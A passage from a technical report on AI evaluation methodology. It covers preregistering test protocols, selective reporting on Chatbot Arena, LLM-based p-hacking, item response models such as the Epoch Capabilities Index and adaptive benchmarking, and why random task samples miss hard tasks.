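| Model version | The exact identifier and access date | Reporting whichever version did best |
| Prompts and tools | The full text, the software, and the time and token limits | Tuning the setup until one model wins |
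| Number of attempts | Runs per task and how to combine them | Keeping the best run |
| Grader | The scoring guide, the AI judge's version, and a rule for disagreements | Moving the pass mark |
| Analysis | The weights, the main measure, and the treatment of invalid answers | Publishing the most flattering average |

Random sampling needs preregistration too. In the worked example of 1,000 tasks, where the true success rate is 78.5%, one random sample of 100 gives an unbiased score. A tester who drew 20 such samples and published only the highest score would report about 86% on average. Preregistering the random seed, the number that determines which tasks are drawn, rules this out.

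The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that solves a task on 40% of tries will solve it at least once in three tries 78% of the time, so its reported success rate depends on whether the protocol counts each try or any success in three. The weighting of scores can also decide a ranking, as it did for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on OmniStepBench. METR's productivity trial applied the same principle of fixing choices in advance by having developers list their tasks before randomization.

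### A template for experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro, a researcher at MIT, wrote her template for experiments that treat language models as participants, such as economic games or tests of human biases. She lists researcher choices that can bias such work, including picking tasks on which the model behaves as expected, which amounts to showcase selection.

Researchers using the template specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on tokens and retries, and the rules for handling refusals. If a language model grades the outputs, they also commit to its version and prompt. Researchers who plan to test several models or prompts must list them all beforehand and report every result. They may change the plan in response to early data if they registered the rule for doing so. Vaccaro's example is to add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%.

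The template also asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried before registering. Otherwise, a researcher could try many setups and register one that works as if it were the first. Researchers can still lie about these earlier attempts, but the lie would be on a dated record.

To show how much a researcher's choices can affect results, Vaccaro tested whether language models show *anchoring*, the human tendency to shift estimates towards an irrelevant number. She crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. Depending on the version, a researcher could have published evidence that models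 anchor like humans, don't anchor, or shift their estimates away from the anchor.

The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Their argument has some merit, since anyone who doubts a result can cheaply rerun the experiment. But Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments also make it easy to search for a desired result. Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, because a rerun reproduces only the version that the researcher chose to report.

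### The design item in Evaluation Cards

A registered protocol helps readers only if they can find it and compare it with what the tester did. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting system that combines benchmark descriptions, run data and model details into one record. The paper reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and arranges the recommendations by stage, from design to publication. The design stage includes an item on preregistering an evaluation's development and design.

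The live platform, however, does not collect these commitments. Reuel and colleagues include only information likely to appear in published material, and leave pre-run protocols and pilot runs to linked registries. They worry that evaluators would ignore a much longer form, as has happened with earlier reporting tools. This is a sensible compromise for adoption, but it leaves the commitments outside the record most readers will consult.

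Across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure had no record of at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Without that information, a reader could not check the result against a protocol even if one existed.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, a public website, is an example of what can happen when testers are free to choose which results to publish after seeing them. Its users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many private variants there before a release and withhold the scores they didn't like. It reports that Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete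 on the site.

Ratings contain random error, so the top-rated of many variants looks better than it is. Suppose all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points (an invented figure). The top-rated variant would, on average, be rated about 20 points too high.

LMArena, the site's operator, replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so a company cannot simply report its highest test score. It also objected that a simulation in the study treated the variants as equally good, which it compared to calling the best shooter in the NBA an average player who got lucky. Companies test variants because the variants differ, and picking the one users prefer improves the product.

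Both effects can operate at once. If the true ratings of the 27 variants also varied by 10 points, the one with the highest measured rating would lead the average by about 28 points. Half of that lead would be real, and votes cast after the release would gradually correct the other half. The operator's assurance has also failed at least once, in April 2025, when Meta advertised the arena rating of a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation but publicly released a different version that ranked far lower.

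Singh and colleagues recommended that the site ban companies from withdrawing scores and limit the number of private variants. Preregistration would work similarly. A company could still test 27 variants, but before the votes that count, it would have to name the one it planned to release. Otherwise, it would have to publish all 27 scores.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration is most convincing when the data do not exist yet. AI evaluations rarely meet this condition, since anyone can run a released model privately, see the result and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the experiment first and running it on the first suitable model released after that.

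They studied researchers who use language models to label data. Such a researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion, a form of *p-hacking*, which means trying analyses until one produces the wanted result. To catch false results, they chose two questions with known answers:

- Did AI write these peer reviews? The 100 reviews date from 2020, before public chatbots, so the true share is zero.
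- Did people eat less on the second of two days? The 100 pairs of food diaries come from people who received no treatment, and the second day was lower in about half.

The study tried 11 configurations, varying the wording, examples, randomness settings and number of items per prompt. A configuration gave a false result if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

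Thomas and colleagues first ran these on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026 they registered the data, configurations, thresholds and a rule for which future models would be eligible. Six eligible models followed between 31 March and 27 May. The first, Grok 4.20, was the official test, and the other five were follow-ups.

The table shows how often a false result on one model held on the next model. The bottom row is a count from their published results.

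| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False results followed by a later model | 23 | 44 |
| Held on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Disappeared on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Official test: held on Grok 4.20 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 6 |
| False results among all usable runs | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |

Across both tasks, the next model would have exposed roughly three in four false results, and the official test exposed six of seven. These figures measure how often false results were detected, so they don't estimate how many findings about AI are correct in general.

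The bottom row helps to explain the pattern. On the food diaries, a configuration that gave a false result on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% rate for all runs. Most of these false results were therefore apparently due to chance, which acted separately on each model. On the peer reviews, the repeat rate was 26%, compared with 12% for all runs, so some configurations did tend to give false results on several models.

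The false results were also mostly small. Only two of the 44 diary results reached 59%, which Thomas and colleagues give as the threshold for statistical significance with 100 pairs. They chose the lower threshold to detect shifts of about three points. The study is therefore better evidence about small distortions than about a prompt that strongly pushes every model towards one answer.

The official test also has a minor flaw. Its seven false results came from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released 20 days before the registration. Thomas and colleagues disclose that this model was not on the registered list of pilot models. This probably made little difference, because none of the five false results from GPT-5.3, the latest model on the list, held on Grok 4.20.

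Committing to a single configuration prevents researchers from searching for one that produces a false result. Waiting for a newer model would not have given the same protection, because Grok 4.20 also produced false results in five of 22 combinations of task and configuration.

A researcher could also try to beat the protocol by registering the configuration that had misled models most often. Thomas and colleagues tried two such strategies, and the next model still exposed at least 60% of false results under both. When all the models came from one company, it exposed at least 50%, though these groups of models were small.

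Honest researchers lose little by following the protocol. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in most pairs, the effect replicated on the next model about as often as in a rerun on the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10 days for the next model release.

### Criteria locked in version control

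Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used software tools to make later changes to the evaluation criteria visible. The study tested whether models can work out unfamiliar laws of physics. In one invented world, force produces speed instead of acceleration; in another, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second; and a third follows Aristotle's physics. The models read everyday descriptions of events, proposed rules, restated them precisely, made predictions and reviewed their own work.

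For each world, Zhang put the prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts in one file before collecting results. A program computed the file's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Zhang stored the file in Git, which records every version, and an automatic check blocked any edit that changed the hash. To correct a flaw, Zhang had to issue a new version and flag the change in the results.

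These checks work best against accidental or quiet edits. An owner who wanted to cheat could update the file and the fingerprint together, or rewrite the project's history, and go undetected unless somebody else held a copy. A public registry that timestamps submissions itself gives outsiders better evidence of the date.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts per world. Together they passed 6 of 15 attempts in the force world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none in the decaying world. The force world results show why the pass rule needs to be set in advance. An attempt passed only if its content was correct and its set of rules was well organised. Claude passed three attempts, GPT two and Gemini one. If only content had counted, GPT would have passed all five and come first, so someone who chose the pass rule after seeing the results could have chosen which model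 won.

The criteria were locked but still flawed. A model failed if its proposed rules contained a banned physics term, even if only to say that the term did not apply. Two AI judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, graded the work, so each judged its own company's entry. If they disagreed on more than 25% of a round's outputs, a human settled the disputed cases, but nobody reviewed errors that both judges made.

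### Frontier Lag: a registered audit and its deviations

Preregistration can also constrain audits of published evaluations. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. A language model selected 18,574 eligible papers from 112,303 candidates found in OpenAlex, a database of research publications. The audit then compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

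For 12,668 papers, Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate how far the paper's best model was behind the frontier. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on one registered assumption. Most papers don't report when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points with no delay and 3.83 with a one-year delay. Among the 746 papers that stated a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points, but those papers aren't typical of the rest, since 28% of medical papers state a date and only 5% of coding papers do. The finding that academic tests lag is solid, but the claim that they are "almost a generation behind" is much less certain. Registering the 180-day rule stopped the researchers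 from picking the delay that gave the most striking number, but 180 days could still be wrong.

Another registered rule gave results that depended on a one-day difference in a release date. To measure how often researchers tested a weaker model when its maker also offered a stronger one, the audit paired models released within 90 days of each other. In the database, the release dates of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are exactly 90 days apart, and this pair supplied 2,588 of the 4,014 comparisons. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes the interval 91 days. Using that date excludes the pair and lowers the median gap between paired models from 12.63 points to 8.54.

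Gringras and Salahshoor record their deviations from the plan. They extracted information from the papers with a DeepSeek model instead of the planned GPT-5.4 mini, because it cost about 7% as much per token, and they checked it against other models. They left two planned variables out of a regression and skipped a check based on what models cost at the time of each test, because they had no historical prices. None of these changes is obviously self-serving, and readers can judge them because the original plan is public. The registration is timestamped before the preprint, which is weaker protection than a timestamp before the analysis.

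The plan also committed them to reporting a failed prediction. They had expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions, but found no clear difference.

### A fixed sample can still be biased

Preregistration constrains only the choices made after the plan is public. If a tester registers a list of tasks that an earlier model failed, later models will still score too low on it, as in the worked example. Registration may also make such a score look more trustworthy than it is.

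Frontier Lag has this limit too, since its keyword search found an estimated 60% of the eligible papers in two large topics. The missed papers seem to lag slightly more than the ones it found, so the effect on the main result is probably small. These estimates were possible only because Frontier Lag also sampled the papers that its search had left out. Any tester with a larger list of tasks could run the same check.

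Models change quickly, so a protocol tied to an exact version may cover an outdated model by the time the results appear. Prompts written for one generation may also work poorly on the next. The Remote Labor Index gave agents much more time as they improved, and keeping the original limit would have understated their abilities. The tester can register a rule for choosing future models, as Thomas and colleagues did, run the fixed setup once, and report any improved setup separately as exploratory.

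Publishing tasks in advance also lets developers train on them, either deliberately or by accident when they collect web pages. The risk is greater when testers preregister an evaluation of a future model, because its developer may still be gathering training data. Testers can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the task file and release the tasks after the run. But testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to its servers, so the tasks are fully secret only until the first run.

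Registering the sampling frame and the sampling rule is better than registering the tasks. A tester could commit to drawing 200 tickets at random from those that a group of companies will close in the month after a model's release, and could specify in advance the grounds for excluding any. Nobody could train that model on the tickets, and the tester could not choose them by their results. But each new model would get different tickets, and one month's might be harder than another's, so comparing models across months would require a way to put the different sets of tickets on one scale.

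## Item response models of ability and difficulty

Exam boards must compare pupils who sat different papers, which is much the same problem a tester has when the tickets change every month. One solution, now also used by AI researchers, is *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together from the record of who solved what. IRT can correct a score for unusually hard or easy tasks, but only by making strong assumptions about how AI models and tasks behave.

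### From odds to ability and difficulty

Give each model a strength and each task a resistance, and suppose that the odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing it) equal strength divided by resistance. A model with twice the strength then has twice the odds on every task. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If θ is the logarithm of the strength and b the logarithm of the resistance, then

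log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

and solving for the chance of success gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

In the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, an AI model's chance of success on a task depends only on the difference between its *ability* θ and the task's *difficulty* b. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when the task is one unit easier and 88% when it is two units easier. METR's success-duration curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time humans take on the task in place of difficulty.

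The predictions depend only on the difference between θ and b, so the scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction. Researchers therefore choose the zero by convention, for example by setting one task's difficulty to 0.

The two-parameter model adds the task's *discrimination*, a, which measures how sharply success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

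A model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time if the task's discrimination, a, is 2, but only 55% of the time if a is 0.2. Whether a model solves a task with such low discrimination is therefore weak evidence of its ability.

### Two models that both score 73%

Suppose model A has ability 1 and attempts tasks of difficulty 0, while model B has ability 0 and attempts tasks of difficulty −1. Each is one unit above its tasks, so both score 73%. On shared tasks they would score differently:

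| Model | Tasks of difficulty −1 | Tasks of difficulty 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A (ability 1) | 88% | 73% |
| B (ability 0) | 73% | 50% |

A third model can also provide the link. If model C scores 82% on B's tasks and 62% on A's, its log-odds are 1.5 and 0.5, so A's tasks are one unit harder than B's. A and B did equally well on their own tasks, so A's ability is one unit higher than B's. A tester could link monthly batches of tickets the same way, by running one older model on every batch.

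Without any link, more data doesn't help. The two 73% scores are just as consistent with A and B being equally able and their tasks being equally hard. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has a milder form of this problem. According to an independent web profile of Epoch AI, Anthropic added hundreds of mostly private benchmarks to Epoch's public data, but the overlap is so sparse that its scores are not directly comparable with the published ones.

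### Which biased choices the model corrects

The correction works because difficulty cancels out when two models attempt the same task. In the one-parameter model,

P(only A solves it) / P(only B solves it) = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

On tasks of difficulty 0, A succeeds where B fails 37% of the time, and B succeeds where A fails 13% of the time. On tasks of difficulty −1, the figures are 24% and 9%. The ratio is about 2.7 in both cases. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) calls this separation of test-takers' characteristics from those of the tasks the invariance property of IRT. A tester who picks mostly hard or mostly easy tasks can still correctly estimate the gap in ability between A and B.

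A model's success rate on real work depends on both its ability and the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose half of a task population has difficulty −1 and half has difficulty 1. A model of ability 1 succeeds on 88% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, or 69% overall. On a test with nine hard tasks for every easy one, it would score 54%. A tester who knows the difficulties can work out the ability from this test, but calculating the 69% also requires knowing the mix of difficulties in the population. The tester can learn that mix only from a representative sample of the population's tasks. IRT can reduce the number of tasks an expensive model has to attempt, because cheaper models can attempt the large random sample that establishes the mix.

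The correction fails if the tester picked the tasks using the results of the models being compared. If the test contains only tasks that model A failed, A is the only model with no successes, so the fit gives A the lowest ability that the fitting settings allow.

The same choice can also distort the difficulties. Suppose five models of ability 0 attempt a large pool of tasks of difficulty 0, and each solves half. A benchmark builder keeps only the tasks that the first model failed. The first model now scores 0% and the others still score 50%, an average of 40%. If the builder holds the abilities at 0 and estimates difficulty from all five models, the tasks appear to have a difficulty of 0.4. A new model that solves half of them then gets an ability of 0.4, which implies that it would solve 60% of the original pool, when it would actually solve 50%. Leaving the first model out of the calibration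 removes the error in this example. With real models, this would remove only part of the error, because related models fail many of the same tasks.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated tests with missing results, difficulty gaps and biased selection, and argues that IRT recovers the truth where simple averages fail. However, its data outside language processing came from the two-parameter model itself, and it acknowledges that this favours methods that model difficulty. The simulation therefore supports IRT when that model holds, but is weak evidence that real tasks follow it.

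### Too few models to calibrate difficulty

An exam board can try out a question on thousands of pupils, but a new agent benchmark may have results from only 20 models. If a task has average difficulty and a discrimination of 1, and the models' abilities have a standard deviation of one unit, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is about half a unit, which is enough to change a model's predicted chance of success from 50% to 62%. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) found in simulations that this error shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Running the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its results but doesn't increase the number of models.

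These errors matter most when a tester picks tasks by their estimated difficulty. Suppose true difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Tasks with an estimated difficulty of 2 will have an average true difficulty of 1.6, because some look hard only by chance. A tester who builds a "hard" set from such estimates and then uses the same estimates to score new models will overrate those models.

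Takayama and Shimizu propose a method that fits ordinary right-or-wrong records together with the probabilities that models gave to the right answers on multiple-choice questions. Some evaluations record these probabilities, which are more informative than whether each answer was right. In one simulated comparison that started with right-or-wrong records from 100 models, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the task estimates slightly more than adding 100 with right-or-wrong records. But adding a few right-or-wrong records to a sample of probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives noisy and precise records equal weight.

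They also applied it to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions, using 6,544 model entries from two leaderboards. One leaderboard recorded whether each answer was right, and the other recorded the probability the model gave to the right answer. Only 22 entries appeared on both. For these, the right-or-wrong records tended to produce higher ability estimates, probably because a model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% scores 1 on the first leaderboard and 0.6 on the second. Shared models can link two tests only if the tests measure success in the same way.

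The method is also less useful for tests of real work. Many reasoning models don't produce usable probabilities, and a spreadsheet or a software patch has no list of answer options.

Fitting can also fail when there are many models. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, used results for 2,211 models on six benchmarks. A standard IRT program failed to converge on four of the benchmarks. Their method worked on all six and ran at least 41 times as fast as the fastest alternative.

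### One number for an uneven profile

The main objection to these models is that they give each test-taker a single ability. If test-taker A has a higher ability than test-taker B, the models predict that A has better odds on every task, whether it involves code, contracts or photographs.

Suppose system A has an ability of 2 in coding and 0 in reading images, system B has 1 in both, and every task has difficulty 1. On a test with equal numbers of coding and image tasks, A solves 73% of the coding tasks and 27% of the image tasks, while B solves 50% of each. Both score 50% overall, so a single-ability model rates them equal. A's uneven profile appears only in the *residuals*, the gaps between predicted and actual results, because A scores 23 points above the prediction on coding and 23 points below it on images. If 80% of the tasks are coding, A scores 64% and looks clearly better than B,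 which still scores 50%. IRT can correct for choosing hard tasks, but a single-ability model cannot correct for choosing too many tasks of one kind. Wang and colleagues found this kind of skew in existing agent benchmarks.

The two-parameter model also changes what each task counts for. The fitted ability is the one that satisfies

Σ aⱼyⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 if the model solved task j and 0 if not, and Pⱼ is its predicted chance. A task's discrimination therefore acts as its weight. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 90% of a job's tasks and has a discrimination of 0.5, while logic puzzles make up 10% and have a discrimination of 2 (all invented figures). The puzzles then get 31% of the weight. Tasks that rank models differently from the rest tend to get low discrimination, so the evidence against a single ability has the least influence on the estimate.

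In the MMLU data, Takayama and Shimizu fitted each subject separately and found zero discrimination for 121 of 270 high school mathematics questions, but for only 5 of 193 on government and politics. The questions with zero discrimination had no effect on the ability estimates. The mathematics questions were hard for these models, so some of the zeros may reflect guessing.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which is evidence for a single underlying ability. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The paper also notes that some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since models released years apart differ on almost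 any task.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted combinations of benchmarks that best explain the differences between models. The first combination gave every benchmark a positive weight and explained about half the variance. The second was barely distinguishable from noise, but it separated Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong on agentic tasks and weaker on vision and mathematics, from others such as GPT-5. Filling in missing scores from similar data points may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

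A dominant first dimension has two possible explanations. In the article's "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything. In its "contingent" world, skills are separate but rise together because developers work on all of them. Scores look much the same in both worlds, but task selection matters much more in the contingent one. Coding results are a good guide to legal work if one ability drives everything, but a poor one to any job that developers have not worked on if the skills are separate. Epoch AI treats Claude's profile as weak evidence for the contingent world. A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

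### Several abilities, and tasks that favour some models

A multidimensional model gives each test-taker several abilities and each task a separate weight for each one. With two abilities,

log(P / (1 − P)) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

where d sets how hard the task is. The fit can now record that A is better at coding and B at images, but it must estimate many more numbers from the same results.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fits humans and AI models together on four abilities. Humans do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and poorly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the hardest part of GPQA, skilled generalists score 22%, below the 25% they would get by guessing, while the best model scores about 95%. No single scale can reproduce both results, and the one-dimensional version had to drop eight benchmarks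 that humans find easy. The four-ability version kept them and predicted held-out scores much better.

The results fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, and an average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit found different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore required the fit to rate experts at least as high as generalists on every ability, and made it favor improvement with each new release in a model family. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. One of the four abilities rests mainly on old question-answering benchmarks that nobody has run on current models.

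A narrower check looks for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when test-takers from two groups have the same ability but different chances on a particular task. In the one-parameter model, the tester adds a term δ for one group:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b + δ

If δ differs clearly from zero, the task favours one group. A tester could use this to find the coding tasks on which Claude models do better than their ability predicts. But the tester must first match the groups on ability using the rest of the test, so if every task favours Claude by the same amount, the advantage raises Claude's estimated ability and the check does not detect it.

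*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares versions of a benchmark in different languages. Language itself affects how well models do, so there is no clean way to match them on ability. The paper instead checks whether the questions keep the same order of difficulty and discrimination in every language. This shows whether the test is consistent overall, but formally checking each question would require a separate analysis.

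### Fluid Benchmarking: choosing tasks for each model

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use IRT to choose which tasks each model gets. Their test starts every model on the same question. After each answer, it re-estimates the model's ability and picks the remaining question that would reveal the most about that ability, usually a discriminating one that the model has about an even chance of solving. The next question tends to be harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one, as in computerised school exams.

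Hofmann and colleagues calibrated the questions by fitting a separate two-parameter model to each of six multiple-choice and mathematics benchmarks, using results from 102 language models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during training, giving 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark. They compared the share correct on randomly drawn questions, an IRT score on randomly drawn questions, and the full adaptive test.

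One measure was the gap between a checkpoint's predicted rank and its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The other was how much the score jumped between checkpoints. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | Questions | Random, share correct | Random, IRT | Adaptive, IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank error | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
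| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Fluctuation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

IRT scoring accounts for most of the improvement in ranking, and that improvement nearly disappears at 500 questions. Choosing questions adaptively accounts for most of the reduction in score fluctuation, and that reduction remains large at every test length. Critics had argued that IRT methods make scores fluctuate more. Hofmann and colleagues found this to be true of tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that gives every model the same 100 questions, but not of their own method.

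The adaptive test also avoided faulty questions. On MMLU, a random draw of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and the adaptive selection contained 0.01. A question with a wrong answer key has low discrimination, because better models are no more likely to match the key. Selecting for high discrimination would probably also skip valid questions that test an unusual skill.

The method depends on strong enough calibration models. All questions that none of the 102 models solved get the same maximum difficulty. A test of a much stronger new model would soon reach these questions and could not tell which of them are harder. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration regularly. In a comparison by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, such methods had no reliable advantage on stronger models, which suggests that this problem matters in practice.

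Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate ability for each benchmark because multidimensional models and a single model for all six benchmarks did worse. They tested partly trained models on short questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well adaptive testing would work for agents on long tasks. Testers would also need far more calibration runs for such tasks, and each run would be expensive.

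### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which *Frontier Lag* used to date the models in academic papers, applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on the first, but only 13 on the second.

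The index covered 41 benchmarks in June 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the research behind it, fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, or 19% of the possible combinations. Models that have taken several of the same benchmarks link the benchmarks to one another. The index now includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes give little information about ability.

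For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained 81% of the variation on average. The fit was worse where models specialise. On SWE-bench Verified, it predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, a test with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI aims to include benchmarks in its index that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated, meaning that top models have not yet reached the maximum score. Preferring unsaturated benchmarks selects them by results, and the difficulty term can largely correct for this, but it cannot correct for the mix of subjects. Ho and colleagues say the set is probably biased towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general are far from covering all economically useful tasks. The "general"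 capability is therefore an ability to do well on published AI benchmarks, and if most of those omit legal work, the index will too.

The weight of a question also depends on how builders group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double the weight of its questions without changing the questions or answers. They used benchmark averages because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

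Developers also choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favorable. Developers can still train towards popular benchmarks, which would raise a model's index without improving its performance on other tasks as much.

Distances on the scale need similar caution. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this equivalence follows from the logistic formula. The forum post *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. A different S-shaped curve could preserve most of the ranking but change how fast progress appears to be.

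Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much the choice of benchmarks affects a model's score. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates capability from the mathematics or software benchmarks alone. For example, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is stronger in mathematics than in other areas. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most Claude generations score higher in software than overall. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their overall scores in mathematics, a smaller gap than earlier models had.

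These versions recover some of the profile lost in the single number, but they use the same two anchors in every domain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150 in mathematics, software and overall. Each model therefore looks equally strong in every domain by construction, although Epoch AI's own analysis put the two at opposite ends of its second dimension. The rescaling also forces all domains to advance at the same overall pace, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether AI is improving faster at mathematics or at software.

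Difficulty on the index also means difficulty for AI models, not for people. A low mathematics score means that a Claude model is behind other models of similar general ability, but it does not show whether a human mathematician would find the problems easy.

The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where most models score close to zero. The curve is almost flat there, and a move from 1% to 2% could reflect a real gain or a lucky answer. Ho and colleagues think the fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks until stronger models score nearer the middle of the range.

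## Hard and rare tasks: what a representative sample misses

A random sample contains hard and rare tasks only in proportion to how common they are. If 5% of an occupation's tasks are hard, 30 tasks drawn at random will include no hard ones about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, but Patwardhan and colleagues published only five for each. Five tasks drawn at random would include no hard ones about 77% of the time.

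Measuring success on hard tasks takes more than one of them. If 5% of tasks are hard, a tester has to run 600 random tasks to expect 30 hard ones. A tester needs about 3,000 random tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a kind of task that makes up one in a thousand.

### Why easy tasks separate models poorly

Tasks that a model nearly always solves also add little to a comparison with other models. In the one-parameter item response model, a task's *information* about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and 0.0475, about a fifth as much, for one it solves 95% of the time. The information falls to half its maximum at success rates of about 15% and 85% (Ndzomga, 2026, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*).

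Suppose one model's ability is half a unit above another's. On tasks that the weaker model solves 50% of the time, the stronger one solves 62%, and the gap reaches twice its standard error with about 130 tasks. On tasks that the weaker model solves 95% of the time, the stronger one solves 96.9%, and reaching twice the standard error takes about 850 tasks.

Easy tasks don't make an estimate of how much work a model can do less accurate, because success on them varies little. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about two percentage points for a 95% success rate and five for a 50% rate. A representative sample of mostly easy work can therefore keep measuring success on that work accurately long after it has stopped telling the best models apart.

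### A benchmark as a spread of difficulties

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a benchmark by where its questions lie on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. A model has a success rate at each point on the scale, and its score is the average of those rates at the points where the benchmark has questions. The score can mislead if too many questions lie in one part of the scale or none lie in another.

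They measure the first fault as the average distance that the questions would have to move along the scale to match a target distribution. They call this the mismatch, and prove that

|lead on the benchmark − lead under the target| ≤ L × mismatch

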